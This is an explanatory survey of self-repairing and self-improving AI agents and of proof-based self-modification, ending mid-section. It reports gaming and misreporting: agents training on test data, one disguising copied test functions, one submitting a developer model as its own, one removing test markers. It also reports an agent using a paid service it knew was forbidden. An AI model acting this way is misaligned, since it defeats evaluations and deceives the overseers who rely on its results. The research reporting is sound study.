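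MOSS begins by collecting failures. It regularly scans recent conversations, scores them on points that a good answer should cover, and adds the weak passages to a batch. A user's complaint also starts a scan of this kind. Once someone starts a repair, MOSS scores the original failures as a baseline and then goes through seven stages, which Cai and colleagues call Locate, Plan, Plan-Review, Implement, Code-Review, Task-Evaluate and Verdict. A separate coding agent, such as Claude Code, carries out each stage, while an ordinary program sets their order.

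Cai and colleagues' case study used two auditing tasks, each in Chinese and English. One was to list urgent support tickets and identify those that had missed their deadlines, but OpenClaw typically reported on only some of them. In the Locate stage, the coding agent found that the model often put several lookups into one command, and that the harness then returned the results jumbled together. The plan was to block such commands and add a hint when a result covered several items. After the plan passed review, the coding agent added 177 lines across three files, and the code also passed review. MOSS then built a trial version and ran it several times on both tasks in both languages, in containers isolated from the live system. Task-Evaluate scored the new answers on the same points as the baseline.

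The verdict can be that the batch is fixed, that another round is needed, that the model is not capable enough, or that no change within the present harness would help. The last two give the system a way to stop repairing. If the batch is fixed, MOSS asks the user for permission and swaps in the new version. It then checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If three checks in a row are good, MOSS confirms the swap. Otherwise, it restores the last version known to work. The user's conversations, memory and settings are stored separately, so they survive either way.

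After one round, the mean score on the four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61. This is a large gain, but it was measured on the same tasks that had guided the repair, so it is weak evidence of improvement on other tasks. Only the English version of the second task passed the benchmark's threshold of 0.75 on average, rising from 0.21 to 0.90, while the Chinese version reached only 0.46. With three runs per task, it's hard to know how much of that difference is chance. Cai and colleagues also had the system approve the swap automatically in this test, where a user would normally decide.

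The health checks after the swap establish only that the new version is running and responding. A version that runs smoothly but gives worse answers will pass, leaving the next scan or a user to detect the problem.

Strictly speaking, the case study shows reorganisation or self-improvement more than self-repair, because OpenClaw had not lost an ability to do these audits. The same stages would also work for restoring a lost ability.

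### Repairing the repairer

A program that has shut down cannot start its own replacement. MOSS therefore leaves the swap to a separate supervising program on the host machine, which keeps running while OpenClaw is down. This protects the repair from a fault in the agent, but the supervising program, which MOSS does not edit, can also have faults. Adding a second supervisor to watch the first would not solve this, because the second could have faults too.

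*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent that edits the harness it runs on. The agent works through a batch of tasks, then reads the records and rewrites its harness for the next batch. If an edit damages the harness, it also damages the tool the agent would use to undo the edit.

Xu's solution is a repair session, which starts when an editing session crashes, runs out of time, overflows the model's input, changes nothing or produces code that fails the acceptance check. The agent receives the current harness and the record of the failed session, and must prevent the same kind of failure from happening again. It may add up to 100 lines. The first repair session runs on the current harness. If it fails, up to two more sessions follow, each running on a harness one iteration older than the last. For example, if version 4 is faulty,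 it first tries to repair itself, then version 3 tries to repair it, and then version 2 does. The older versions are used only to repair version 4, so a successful repair keeps the useful changes made after those versions.

Falling back to an older version solves the case in which a recent edit has left the agent unable to work on its own code. It also adds little overhead, since the old versions are already stored. In Xu's main experiments, though, the agent needed a repair session only once. A test script written by the model GLM-5.3-Flash never finished, and the editing session ran out of time. One repair session on the current harness added a time limit for commands, and the next editing session succeeded. The older versions were never needed, so nobody yet knows how well they would work for repairs.

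A fault that entered the code three versions ago is present in all three repairers. In an invented example, each session succeeds 70% of the time and the sessions fail independently, so at least one of three succeeds in 1 − 0.3³ = 97% of cases. If one fault in ten is old enough to disable all three, the figure falls to 0.9 × 0.97 = 88%, and more sessions on the same versions could never raise it above 90%. All the versions also run on the same model, so if the model misdiagnoses a kind of fault, going back to older code is unlikely to help. Keeping a much older version in reserve would avoid more inherited faults, but that version may lack what the repair requires. Xu's original 49-line harness, for instance, could not shorten long outputs and often failed on them.

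An undetected fault is worse, because the repair session never starts. Xu's acceptance check confirms that a new harness runs but doesn't compare its results with those of the old one. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the first edit added code that deleted old parts of a conversation when it grew too long. This code could delete the user's requests, so the agent kept re-inspecting its surroundings and its sessions grew longer. The model mistook this for useless repetition and cut the conversation limit from 480,000 to 48,000 characters over the next three edits, which made the underlying problem worse. Each version passed the check, but the final one performed worse than the original 49-line harness.

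To catch such a fault, someone has to compare the two versions' results on tasks that the old version could do, including tasks that the change broke. In a later stage, Xu had the agent rerun 20 old tasks before each edit. The last edit still added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible, and none of the 20 tasks came from that category.

### The reference state problem

All of these systems compare their present condition with a reference state, which describes how they ought to be. The six-legged robot's reference state is a speed close to the best on its map. MOSS uses the list of points that a good answer should cover, along with the last version known to work. If the reference state is wrong, a more capable repairer will do harm faster.

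If the walking tetrahedron repaired itself without an operator, using a six-link body as its reference state, it would treat the seventh link as an extra part and remove it. The robot would then lose the 66.5% gain in speed, even though every step of the repair worked.

A robot that used speed instead of shape as its reference would keep the new limb, but one that measured distance per step would still discard it. The walking stick makes each step about a quarter shorter, and the robot is faster only because it takes 2.25 times as many steps. With the stick, the robot also turns away from its path and varies much more from step to step, so shedding the limb may be right if the job is to follow a narrow aisle. Whether an addition counts as damage thus depends on what the robot is for, which can't be determined from its body plan.

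If the robot keeps the limb, its reference speed has to change too, as with the search tool that was faster after a repair. Suppose the plain tetrahedron's speed is 100 and the robot looks for a fault when it drops below 90. With the stick, it moves at about 167, so if the threshold stayed at 90, it could lose the whole gain without looking for a fault.

Letting the reference follow recent performance creates the opposite problem. The six-legged robot lowers its predictions after each trial that goes worse than predicted, which also lowers the speed at which it stops searching. With two legs missing, it accepts a gait of 0.17 m/s, about half its undamaged speed. That is sensible on a mission where the legs can't be replaced. In a workshop with spare legs, the same rule would leave the robot damaged even though a mechanic could fix it in minutes. It would be safer to raise the reference automatically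 after repeated gains, and to lower it only temporarily until someone has confirmed that the loss is permanent.

Software has a similar difficulty when its specification changes. Suppose an agent checks whether a company's staff answer urgent tickets within the required four hours. In June, the company shortens the limit to two hours, and a programmer updates the agent's code but forgets the tests. The agent now marks a three-hour reply as late, and the tests count this as an error. To the agent, this looks exactly like a fault introduced by the update. An agent that trusts the tests will find the changed line, restore the four-hour limit and confirm that everything passes. Going through MOSS's seven stages does not prevent this, because each stage works from the same outdated standard.

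MOSS sets its scoring points at the start of a repair, which stops the agent from making a failed repair look successful by changing the standard halfway. But if the company changes its rule after the repair has begun, MOSS still scores the repair on the old points. Its rollback to the last version known to work is also risky, because that version may have been judged to work under the four-hour rule. The rollback would erase a new limit written into the code, but not one stored with the user's settings.

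Designers should keep specifications apart from the code that a repair may replace, and record who changed them and when. If a test is older than the rule it checks, the agent has a reason to suspect the test before it suspects its own code. Without this record, an agent cannot reliably tell a fault from a deliberate change, and it may even treat a correction from the people in charge of it as damage.

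## Agents that rewrite their code or retrain their models

A self-repairing agent works towards a reference state, but an agent trying to exceed its earlier level has no such state and needs another way to choose among possible changes. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with trials on programming tasks.

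### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The process starts with one coding agent, which runs on a language model whose weights never change. The agent has one tool for running terminal commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, an agent from the archive produces an altered copy of itself, which is then tested.

The program picks the parent by chance, but not with equal odds. It gives each agent in the archive the weight

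w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of test tasks the agent has solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20% has a weight of only 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The program therefore favours strong agents but keeps returning to weaker ones it has hardly tried.

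A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request programmers would post on GitHub. The parent carries out the request as it would any programming job, but on a copy of its own code. Because o1 also receives the benchmark's hidden tests, an edit could in principle have included the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

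Testing an agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so the program tests each child in stages. The child first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check whether it can still edit code, and then another 50. It goes on to a further 140 only if it solves more than 40% of these 60 and ranks among the archive's top two. The program stores every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

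After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% at the start. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view a file by line numbers and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only agents that improved on their parents would have discarded those ancestors and prevented this agent from being produced through them.

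Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one component removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are for a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore didn't require an editor that improved itself. The full system's larger gain suggests that better coding agents are also better at editing agents. So does the share of child agents that could still edit code, which was 51% in the full system and 33% with the original editor. However, the full system cost more than twice as much to run, and Zhang and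 colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot.

### A simpler search with a similar gain

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, reported a rise from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their agent, SICA, also edits its own code and keeps an archive, but the best agent so far always writes the next version. "Best" depends on three things:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s).

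Under this formula, a ten-point rise in the score counts as much as saving $2 or one minute per problem. SICA could therefore rank a cheaper agent above a more capable one.

The run took 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. SICA began with a tool that could only overwrite files, and soon wrote tools that change selected lines. In round 9, it added a program that finds where a piece of code is defined. The score fluctuated, going from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. Because 53% was the highest of 16 noisy measurements, it probably overstates the agent's real level somewhat.

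SICA improved little on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It often passed the question to o3-mini, a reasoning model that scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself. The starting system averaged only 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning steps SICA added interrupted the model's own reasoning. Rewriting the harness can do little for a task that the model already handles well on its own.

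### Changing the procedure that proposes changes

In every round, the Darwin Gödel Machine gives o1 the same instructions for diagnosing failures. The instructions are also written for an agent whose job is programming, which is the skill it needs to edit itself. An agent that reviews scientific papers could become a much better reviewer without getting any better at changing its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combined the part that does the task and the part that proposes and makes edits into one program. The editing part can rewrite both, including itself. Its first version is simple and is given the location of the code, the results of earlier versions, the number of rounds left and an instruction to change anything. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, and in the main experiments the agents could not alter the tests or the rule for choosing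 which of them to modify next.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the median. In the main experiment, each run lasted 100 rounds, and the agents had to improve at two tasks at once. They predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and they wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns to move. The agents practised writing reward functions for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one that would get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible.

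| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editing part | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 on paper review overstates what the agents learned. The starting agent scored zero only because it did not return its answer in the required format. Random guesses between "accept" and "reject" would be right about half the time, so the agents' judgement probably improved by closer to 20 points than 71.

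The format problem also makes the controls harder to interpret. A median of zero means that the final agent scored zero in at least three of the five runs, and an agent that answers in the right format is very unlikely to be wrong about every paper. These controls therefore mostly show that a fixed editor often failed to get the agent working. The robot results test the editing part better, because the fixed editor made progress there but still ended well below the full system.

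Hyperagents scored higher on both tasks than the version researchers had adapted by hand, but neither difference was statistically significant. It at least matched that version without anyone designing an editing procedure for these tasks. Robots trained with rewards from Hyperagents nearly always learned to jump, while those trained with rewards from the hand-adapted version often learned only to stand tall.

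Hyperagents did about as well on coding as the original system, raising its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7% over 80 rounds.

The editing part had added to itself a log of scores and a memory for its conclusions, both of which the homeostat lacked. One entry recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer, at 63%, but too harsh, and that version 64 was more balanced, with 61% accuracy. A later entry recorded that version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had dropped to 52%. The next edit added explicit grounds for rejection.

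Zhang and colleagues tested whether such habits were useful elsewhere by moving the evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the editing part and gave it 50 rounds to improve the grader. The original editing part produced a median gain of zero, while the evolved ones produced a gain of 0.630. Moving only the evolved editing part produced a gain of 0.620, while moving only the evolved task part produced 0.100, so the benefit came almost entirely from the editing part.

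This is good evidence that the procedure for making changes had itself improved, although some of the gain must come from fixing the first grader's output format, which had caused it to score zero. The advantage was also mostly in speed. When all parts could change and the runs lasted 200 rounds, the evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original ones 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance.

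### Growing a harness from 49 lines

Xu's agent edits the harness it runs on, with no separate component for editing. The first harness is 49 lines of code, containing a few sentences of instructions, a tool for running commands and a loop that stops when the model replies without using the tool. Each of the five rounds uses 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. Nobody summarises the records of these tasks for the agent or tells it where to look.

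The agent may delete as much code as it likes, but a budget limits how many lines it can add. The limits are 500, 441, 300, 159 and 100 lines, which follow the curve

a_t = 300 + 200 cos(πt/4), for t = 0 to 4.

Engineers often reduce the step size in neural-network training along the same kind of curve, to allow large changes early and only refinements later. Xu introduced the budget after trial runs without one. In those runs, the harness filled up with rules that suited individual tasks, and the model was still making large edits in the last rounds.

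Xu tested the results on tasks from the same five benchmarks that the agents had not worked on. GLM-5.3 gained 5.26 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95, on average over three runs. Both scored about as well as the same model on a professionally built harness, Claude Code for GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.93 points, which could be chance. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model whose harness deleted users' requests, lost 9.23 points.

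Luna scored 8.3 points above its starting score when it ran on Codex, so it could make good use of a better harness, but it could not write one. In its editing sessions, it had to work out from 60 records which failures the harness had caused, then predict how a change would affect four other kinds of work, which is much harder than solving any one of the tasks.

The stronger models improved partly because fewer of their runs failed. With the original harness, 4% to 7% of each model's runs ended in an error, often because a command's output was too long for the model's input. After five rounds, about 2% or less did. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. But more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks it had previously finished with a wrong answer, so its new harness also helped it solve problems.

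### Choosing an edit by comparing runs

Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, base each edit on one failed task, which may have failed for a reason specific to that task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses other records already in the archive. The agent can compare its own runs on two tasks and look for a fault they share. It can also compare its run on a task with that of an agent from another branch. If the other agent succeeded, the first agent works out what the other did differently and adapts the method to its own code, without copying any of the other's code. When the archive offers no useful comparison, the agent works from a single failure.

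Comparing failed tasks helps by narrowing down which parts could be at fault. Suppose two failed tasks each depend on ten parts of the harness, but have only three parts in common. If a single fault caused both failures, it must be in one of those three, so a random guess finds it one time in three instead of one in ten. But if the failures had different causes, the comparison directs the agent to the wrong parts.

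The system takes its rule for choosing parents from the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Ren and colleagues explain that this machine rates an agent by the results of all its descendants, so an agent with a modest score may be a good parent if its descendants do well. Liu and colleagues used the Huxley-Gödel Machine as their control, with the same starting agent and model, 24 edits and 200 test runs.

On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with the Huxley machine and to 78.3% with the Mendel machine, a difference of three tasks between the two. The gap was larger on Polyglot, where the score rose from 50.8% to 77.9% with the Huxley machine and to 93.2% with the Mendel machine. Its Polyglot score was 79.7% without comparisons between two tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between agents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that expense limited the number of independent runs, so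 the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the SWE-bench scores of all these systems: 50.0% for the Darwin machine, 53% for SICA, 56.7% for the Huxley machine in its original test and 78.3% for the Mendel machine. These scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and sets of tasks differ. The Mendel machine's starting agent, which ran on a newer model, solved 68.3% of its tasks before making any edits.

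### Changing weights and architecture

None of these agents changed their models' weights. Zhou and colleagues also list methods that change a coding agent's model weights. Agent-RLVR, for example, trains a model on its own guided retries, and raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 9.4% to 22.4%. But when researchers design the training and decide when to run it, the model is learning in the ordinary way.

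Agents can also do researchers' work of training models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The agents had ten hours on one graphics processor to make the model perform as well as possible on a chosen benchmark. They could search the web, gather data and use any training method, but they could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and medical advice.

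The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1%. Much of the improvement probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the base models to 18.1%. These agents date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

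Some agents have trained models that outperform the developers' versions on narrow tasks. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's instruction-following version. The agent trained its model only for that test, while Google's version has to handle many other tasks.

Rank and colleagues had a language model check the runs for cheating, and gave any run it flagged the score of the untrained model. In the later and larger part of the study, the language model flagged 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it had added "_custom" to the names of functions copied from the test, which made the copying harder to notice. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted the developers' finished version instead.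 GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service, but generated some that way about four and a half hours later. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine also tampered with a test by removing markers the test relied on, according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

In PostTrainBench, each agent trains a separate model and its own weights stay the same, so the benchmark does not involve self-modification. It does measure a skill that an agent would need to retrain itself well. The cheating is also relevant to self-retraining, because an agent that retrained itself on test answers would get a higher score without gaining the ability the score is meant to measure.

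doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that changes a neural network's architecture while the network is still learning. The agent examines the network's internal activity, works out what the network is failing to learn, and can then change the data, the training objective, the weight-update rule or the network itself. For some problems, it writes a small program and inserts it as a new layer. Normal training continues around this "code layer" and adjusts how much the network relies on it.

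One experiment tested networks on carrying out classical computer algorithms. An ordinary network handled the input sizes it had trained on but often failed at sizes in between, even with twice as much training. Adding code layers during training raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. The code can succeed where learned patterns fail because a program applies the same rule to inputs of every size.

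The agent in that experiment was separate from the network, so it was again an outside trainer. But doubleAI also let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent on itself. With a code layer that reads the model's internal activity, its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. This is self-modification in the strict sense if the layer stays in place, and it reaches a deeper part of the agent than any of the harness edits. The gain is modest, though, and such competitions contain few problems.

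The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines, SICA, Hyperagents and Xu's agent are also self-modifying in the strict sense, since each altered version can take over the work of the version that produced it. The case is slightly weaker for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because a separate model decides what to change.

### How far the gains carried over

The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run also outperformed the original agent when run with other models. It solved 33.0% of the tasks with o3-mini, compared with 23.0% for the original agent, and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0%. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. The best agent from the Polyglot run was less adaptable. It beat the original agent by 4.5 points on SWE-bench, and by just over one point on Polyglot with each of two Claude models in place of o3-mini.

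The Mendel machine's changes carried over to new tasks better than the Huxley machine's. Liu and colleagues took the agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder software problems. The starting agent solved 16.7%, the Huxley machine's agent 13.3% and the Mendel machine's agent 26.7%. The Mendel agent that had evolved on SWE-bench Verified also raised the score of a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 45.0% to 75.0% on the same tasks.

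Xu's results help explain why the benefits vary so much. On five unfamiliar benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's new harness averaged 12.47 points above the original. Nearly all of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching a large collection of documents, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness had crashed on 65 of the benchmark's tasks because the search results were too long. The new one shortened long results and answered 57 of those tasks correctly. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.58 points, which could be chance.

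A change to the harness therefore helps in a new setting if the old harness had the same weakness there. This may also be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet benefited so much from the Darwin machine's edits. This model was newer than the one used in the run, and its score of 19.0% suggests that the original harness was limiting its performance.

All these systems mostly edited their tools, memory, handling of long outputs and steps for checking an answer. Xu's agents could add any component, yet all four models began by shortening outputs, limiting how long a command could run and compressing old conversation. These are sensible measures that existing harnesses already include. Such edits can save programmers a great deal of work, but they do not give the model abilities beyond those it could show in a well-built harness.

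### Whether improvement accelerated

SICA's gains shrank over its run, whereas they should have grown if each improvement made the next one easier. Its SWE-bench score rose from 17% to 38% in the first four rounds, to 47% in the next five and to 53% in the five after that. Scores capped at 100% tend to flatten anyway, so odds are a fairer measure. The odds of solving a task tripled in the first period, then rose by 45% in the second and 27% in the third. The scores are noisy, but they show no sign of acceleration.

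The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both did better when the editor could improve, so some compounding occurred. But Zhang and colleagues state that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement, because the model, the tasks and the evaluation method all stayed fixed. A frozen model is a particular limit, because once the harness no longer loses results the model could have produced, further edits can improve results less, as happened with SICA on the reasoning tests.

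A direct test would take editors from several points in a long run, give each the same starting agent and budget, and check whether the gains grew by larger and larger amounts. The mathematics-grading experiment compared two editors, the original and an evolved one. The increase from zero to 0.630 is evidence that the editor improved, but at least one more point would be needed to tell whether it was improving faster.

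## How an agent can know that a change is an improvement

Before accepting a change to itself, an agent can require a proof that the new version is better, or a test in which it does better. A proof covers every situation that its assumptions describe, but someone first has to write those assumptions as formal axioms. Testing avoids that step but covers only the tasks the agent tries. The Gödel machine relies on proof, while the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA rely on tests.

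### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with two programs. One works on the task using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proof search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the machine's lifetime.

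The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making the rewrite is better than not making it. The proof must end in a statement of this form:

u(switch = 1 at time t₁) > u(switch = 0 at time t₁).

If the switch is 1, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. If it is 0, the machine keeps running its present code. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time.

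This rule is demanding because the right-hand side, the utility of carrying on with the present code, includes the value of better rewrites the machine may find later. Suppose a rewrite would give the machine a total reward of 110, but it can expect 125 if it keeps searching. The statement 110 > 125 is false, so the machine cannot prove it unless its axioms are faulty. When the machine does find a proof, it has therefore also proved that further searching is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but this is relative to the machine's axioms, utility function and initial searcher, so a better program may still exist.

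Some proofs of this kind are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make, the machine can prove that it is worthwhile without calculating either utility. But proving that a new editing tool will help a coding agent would require axioms that predict how a language model will use the tool on bugs nobody has reported yet, and no such axioms exist. Some good rewrites have no proof, because Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

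Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives each program time in proportion to its probability, which falls as the program gets longer. In a language with ten instructions, a program of 30 instructions has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so the search can take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program alone.

Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite has no proof, humans can't do much with it either. This is unconvincing, because programmers routinely adopt useful changes based on evidence, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved in the same way.

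### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes how this limits an agent that wants to be sure, before modifying itself, that everything it proves afterwards will be true. The agent cannot establish this even for its present reasoning.

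Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 using "tiling" agents, which build successors with the same important properties, much as a tile repeats across a floor. The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. In plain words, if a formal system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P. With □P standing for "P is provable",

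if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

Suppose a system could prove that all its own proofs are reliable. It could then prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove that statement.

Suppose an agent reasons in a system T and will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor also reasons in T and will press a button only after proving that pressing it is safe. To rely on that proof without seeing it, the first agent must prove in T that if T proves pressing the button is safe, then pressing it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves that pressing the button is safe. The first agent would therefore have to check every action in advance, but a successor is useful largely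 because it can work out things that the first agent has not.

An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each agent in a chain must then use a weaker system than the one before. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. For example, suppose T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, and each later system adds the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor with T₉, which can approve one with T₈. After ten rewrites, the agent has only T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way.

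Several partial solutions exist. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying agent, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The paper also mentions two ways to construct an endless chain of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

Another approach is to change the logic. Löb's theorem follows from three common rules about belief, combined with sentences that refer to themselves. First, an agent that believes A, and believes that A implies B, also believes B. Second, an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A. Third, an agent believes whatever its logic proves. A logic for agents that reason about themselves must weaken at least one of these rules to avoid the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents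 two logics that avoid it.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results for such agents. The simplest concerns an agent that chooses its responses to every possible observation at once. Every plan that includes a self-modification has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If only outward behaviour affects the reward, both plans are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent could plan everything in one calculation.

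An agent that chooses one action at a time may have a reason to modify itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, the agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being green, then green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q). It will therefore choose red whenever q is below one third, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. To prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never faces this kind of coordination failure. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then look for weaker ones.

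The Löbian obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successor. It does not show that a successor with the same reasoning would be unsafe, and it does not affect agents that accept changes based on tests.

### Whether Rice's theorem rules out safe self-modification

A broader objection to proof relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. If safety is such a property, it may seem that no agent can ever know that a rewrite is safe.

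No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a user's files. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P in isolation and deletes one of the user's files if P finishes. This second program is safe only if P runs forever, so a perfect checker could determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved to be impossible.

A self-modifying agent needs to find only one acceptable next version, not judge every possible program, so it can reject any version it fails to verify. A checker that approves only programs with valid proofs of safety will reject some safe programs, but it will not approve an unsafe one if its axioms are correct.

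Designers can also write programs that are easy to prove things about. A tool written in a language with no command for deleting or overwriting files cannot destroy any, and a loop with a limit of 1,000 short steps is certain to finish. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. However, the number of possible events can still be far too large to check one by one.

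Proving that a modified agent will behave safely is difficult mainly because trained weights are hard to reason about and nobody has a formal definition of safe behaviour for something like an office assistant. Neither problem depends on Rice's theorem.

### Selection by luck

Tests avoid the need for axioms, but they can mislead an agent that compares many versions of itself. Suppose an agent writes 20 variants, and each has a 50% chance of solving any task, exactly like the original. The agent tests every variant on 60 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. A single score has a standard error of

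√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors too high, which is 12 points. The winner will therefore seem to solve about 62% of tasks, although nothing has improved.

If an agent tests 20 variants of itself on 60 tasks, and each variant has a 50% chance of solving each task, the best score will average about 62%, which is 12 points too high. Testing the winner on 60 fresh tasks will usually reveal the error, because its expected score there is 50%. But if the agent tests all 20 variants on the fresh tasks and again keeps the best, that score will be too high by the same amount on average. Using 240 tasks instead of 60 halves the average error to 6 points, while comparing 100 variants on 60 tasks raises it to 16. The error is often smaller in practice, because variants of one agent tend to solve the same tasks.

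Even a single variant can outscore the agent by luck. If the two have equal ability and each attempts 60 tasks, the variant will score higher about 46% of the time. A rule that accepts any higher score would accept nearly half of all edits that don't change the agent's ability.

### A margin and a cap

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyses a related problem, in which an agent becomes so flexible that its scores no longer reliably measure its ability. In the paper's model, the agent makes a change whenever it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility on the evidence it has. Even when the proof is correct, the agent may fit that evidence better without doing better on new cases.

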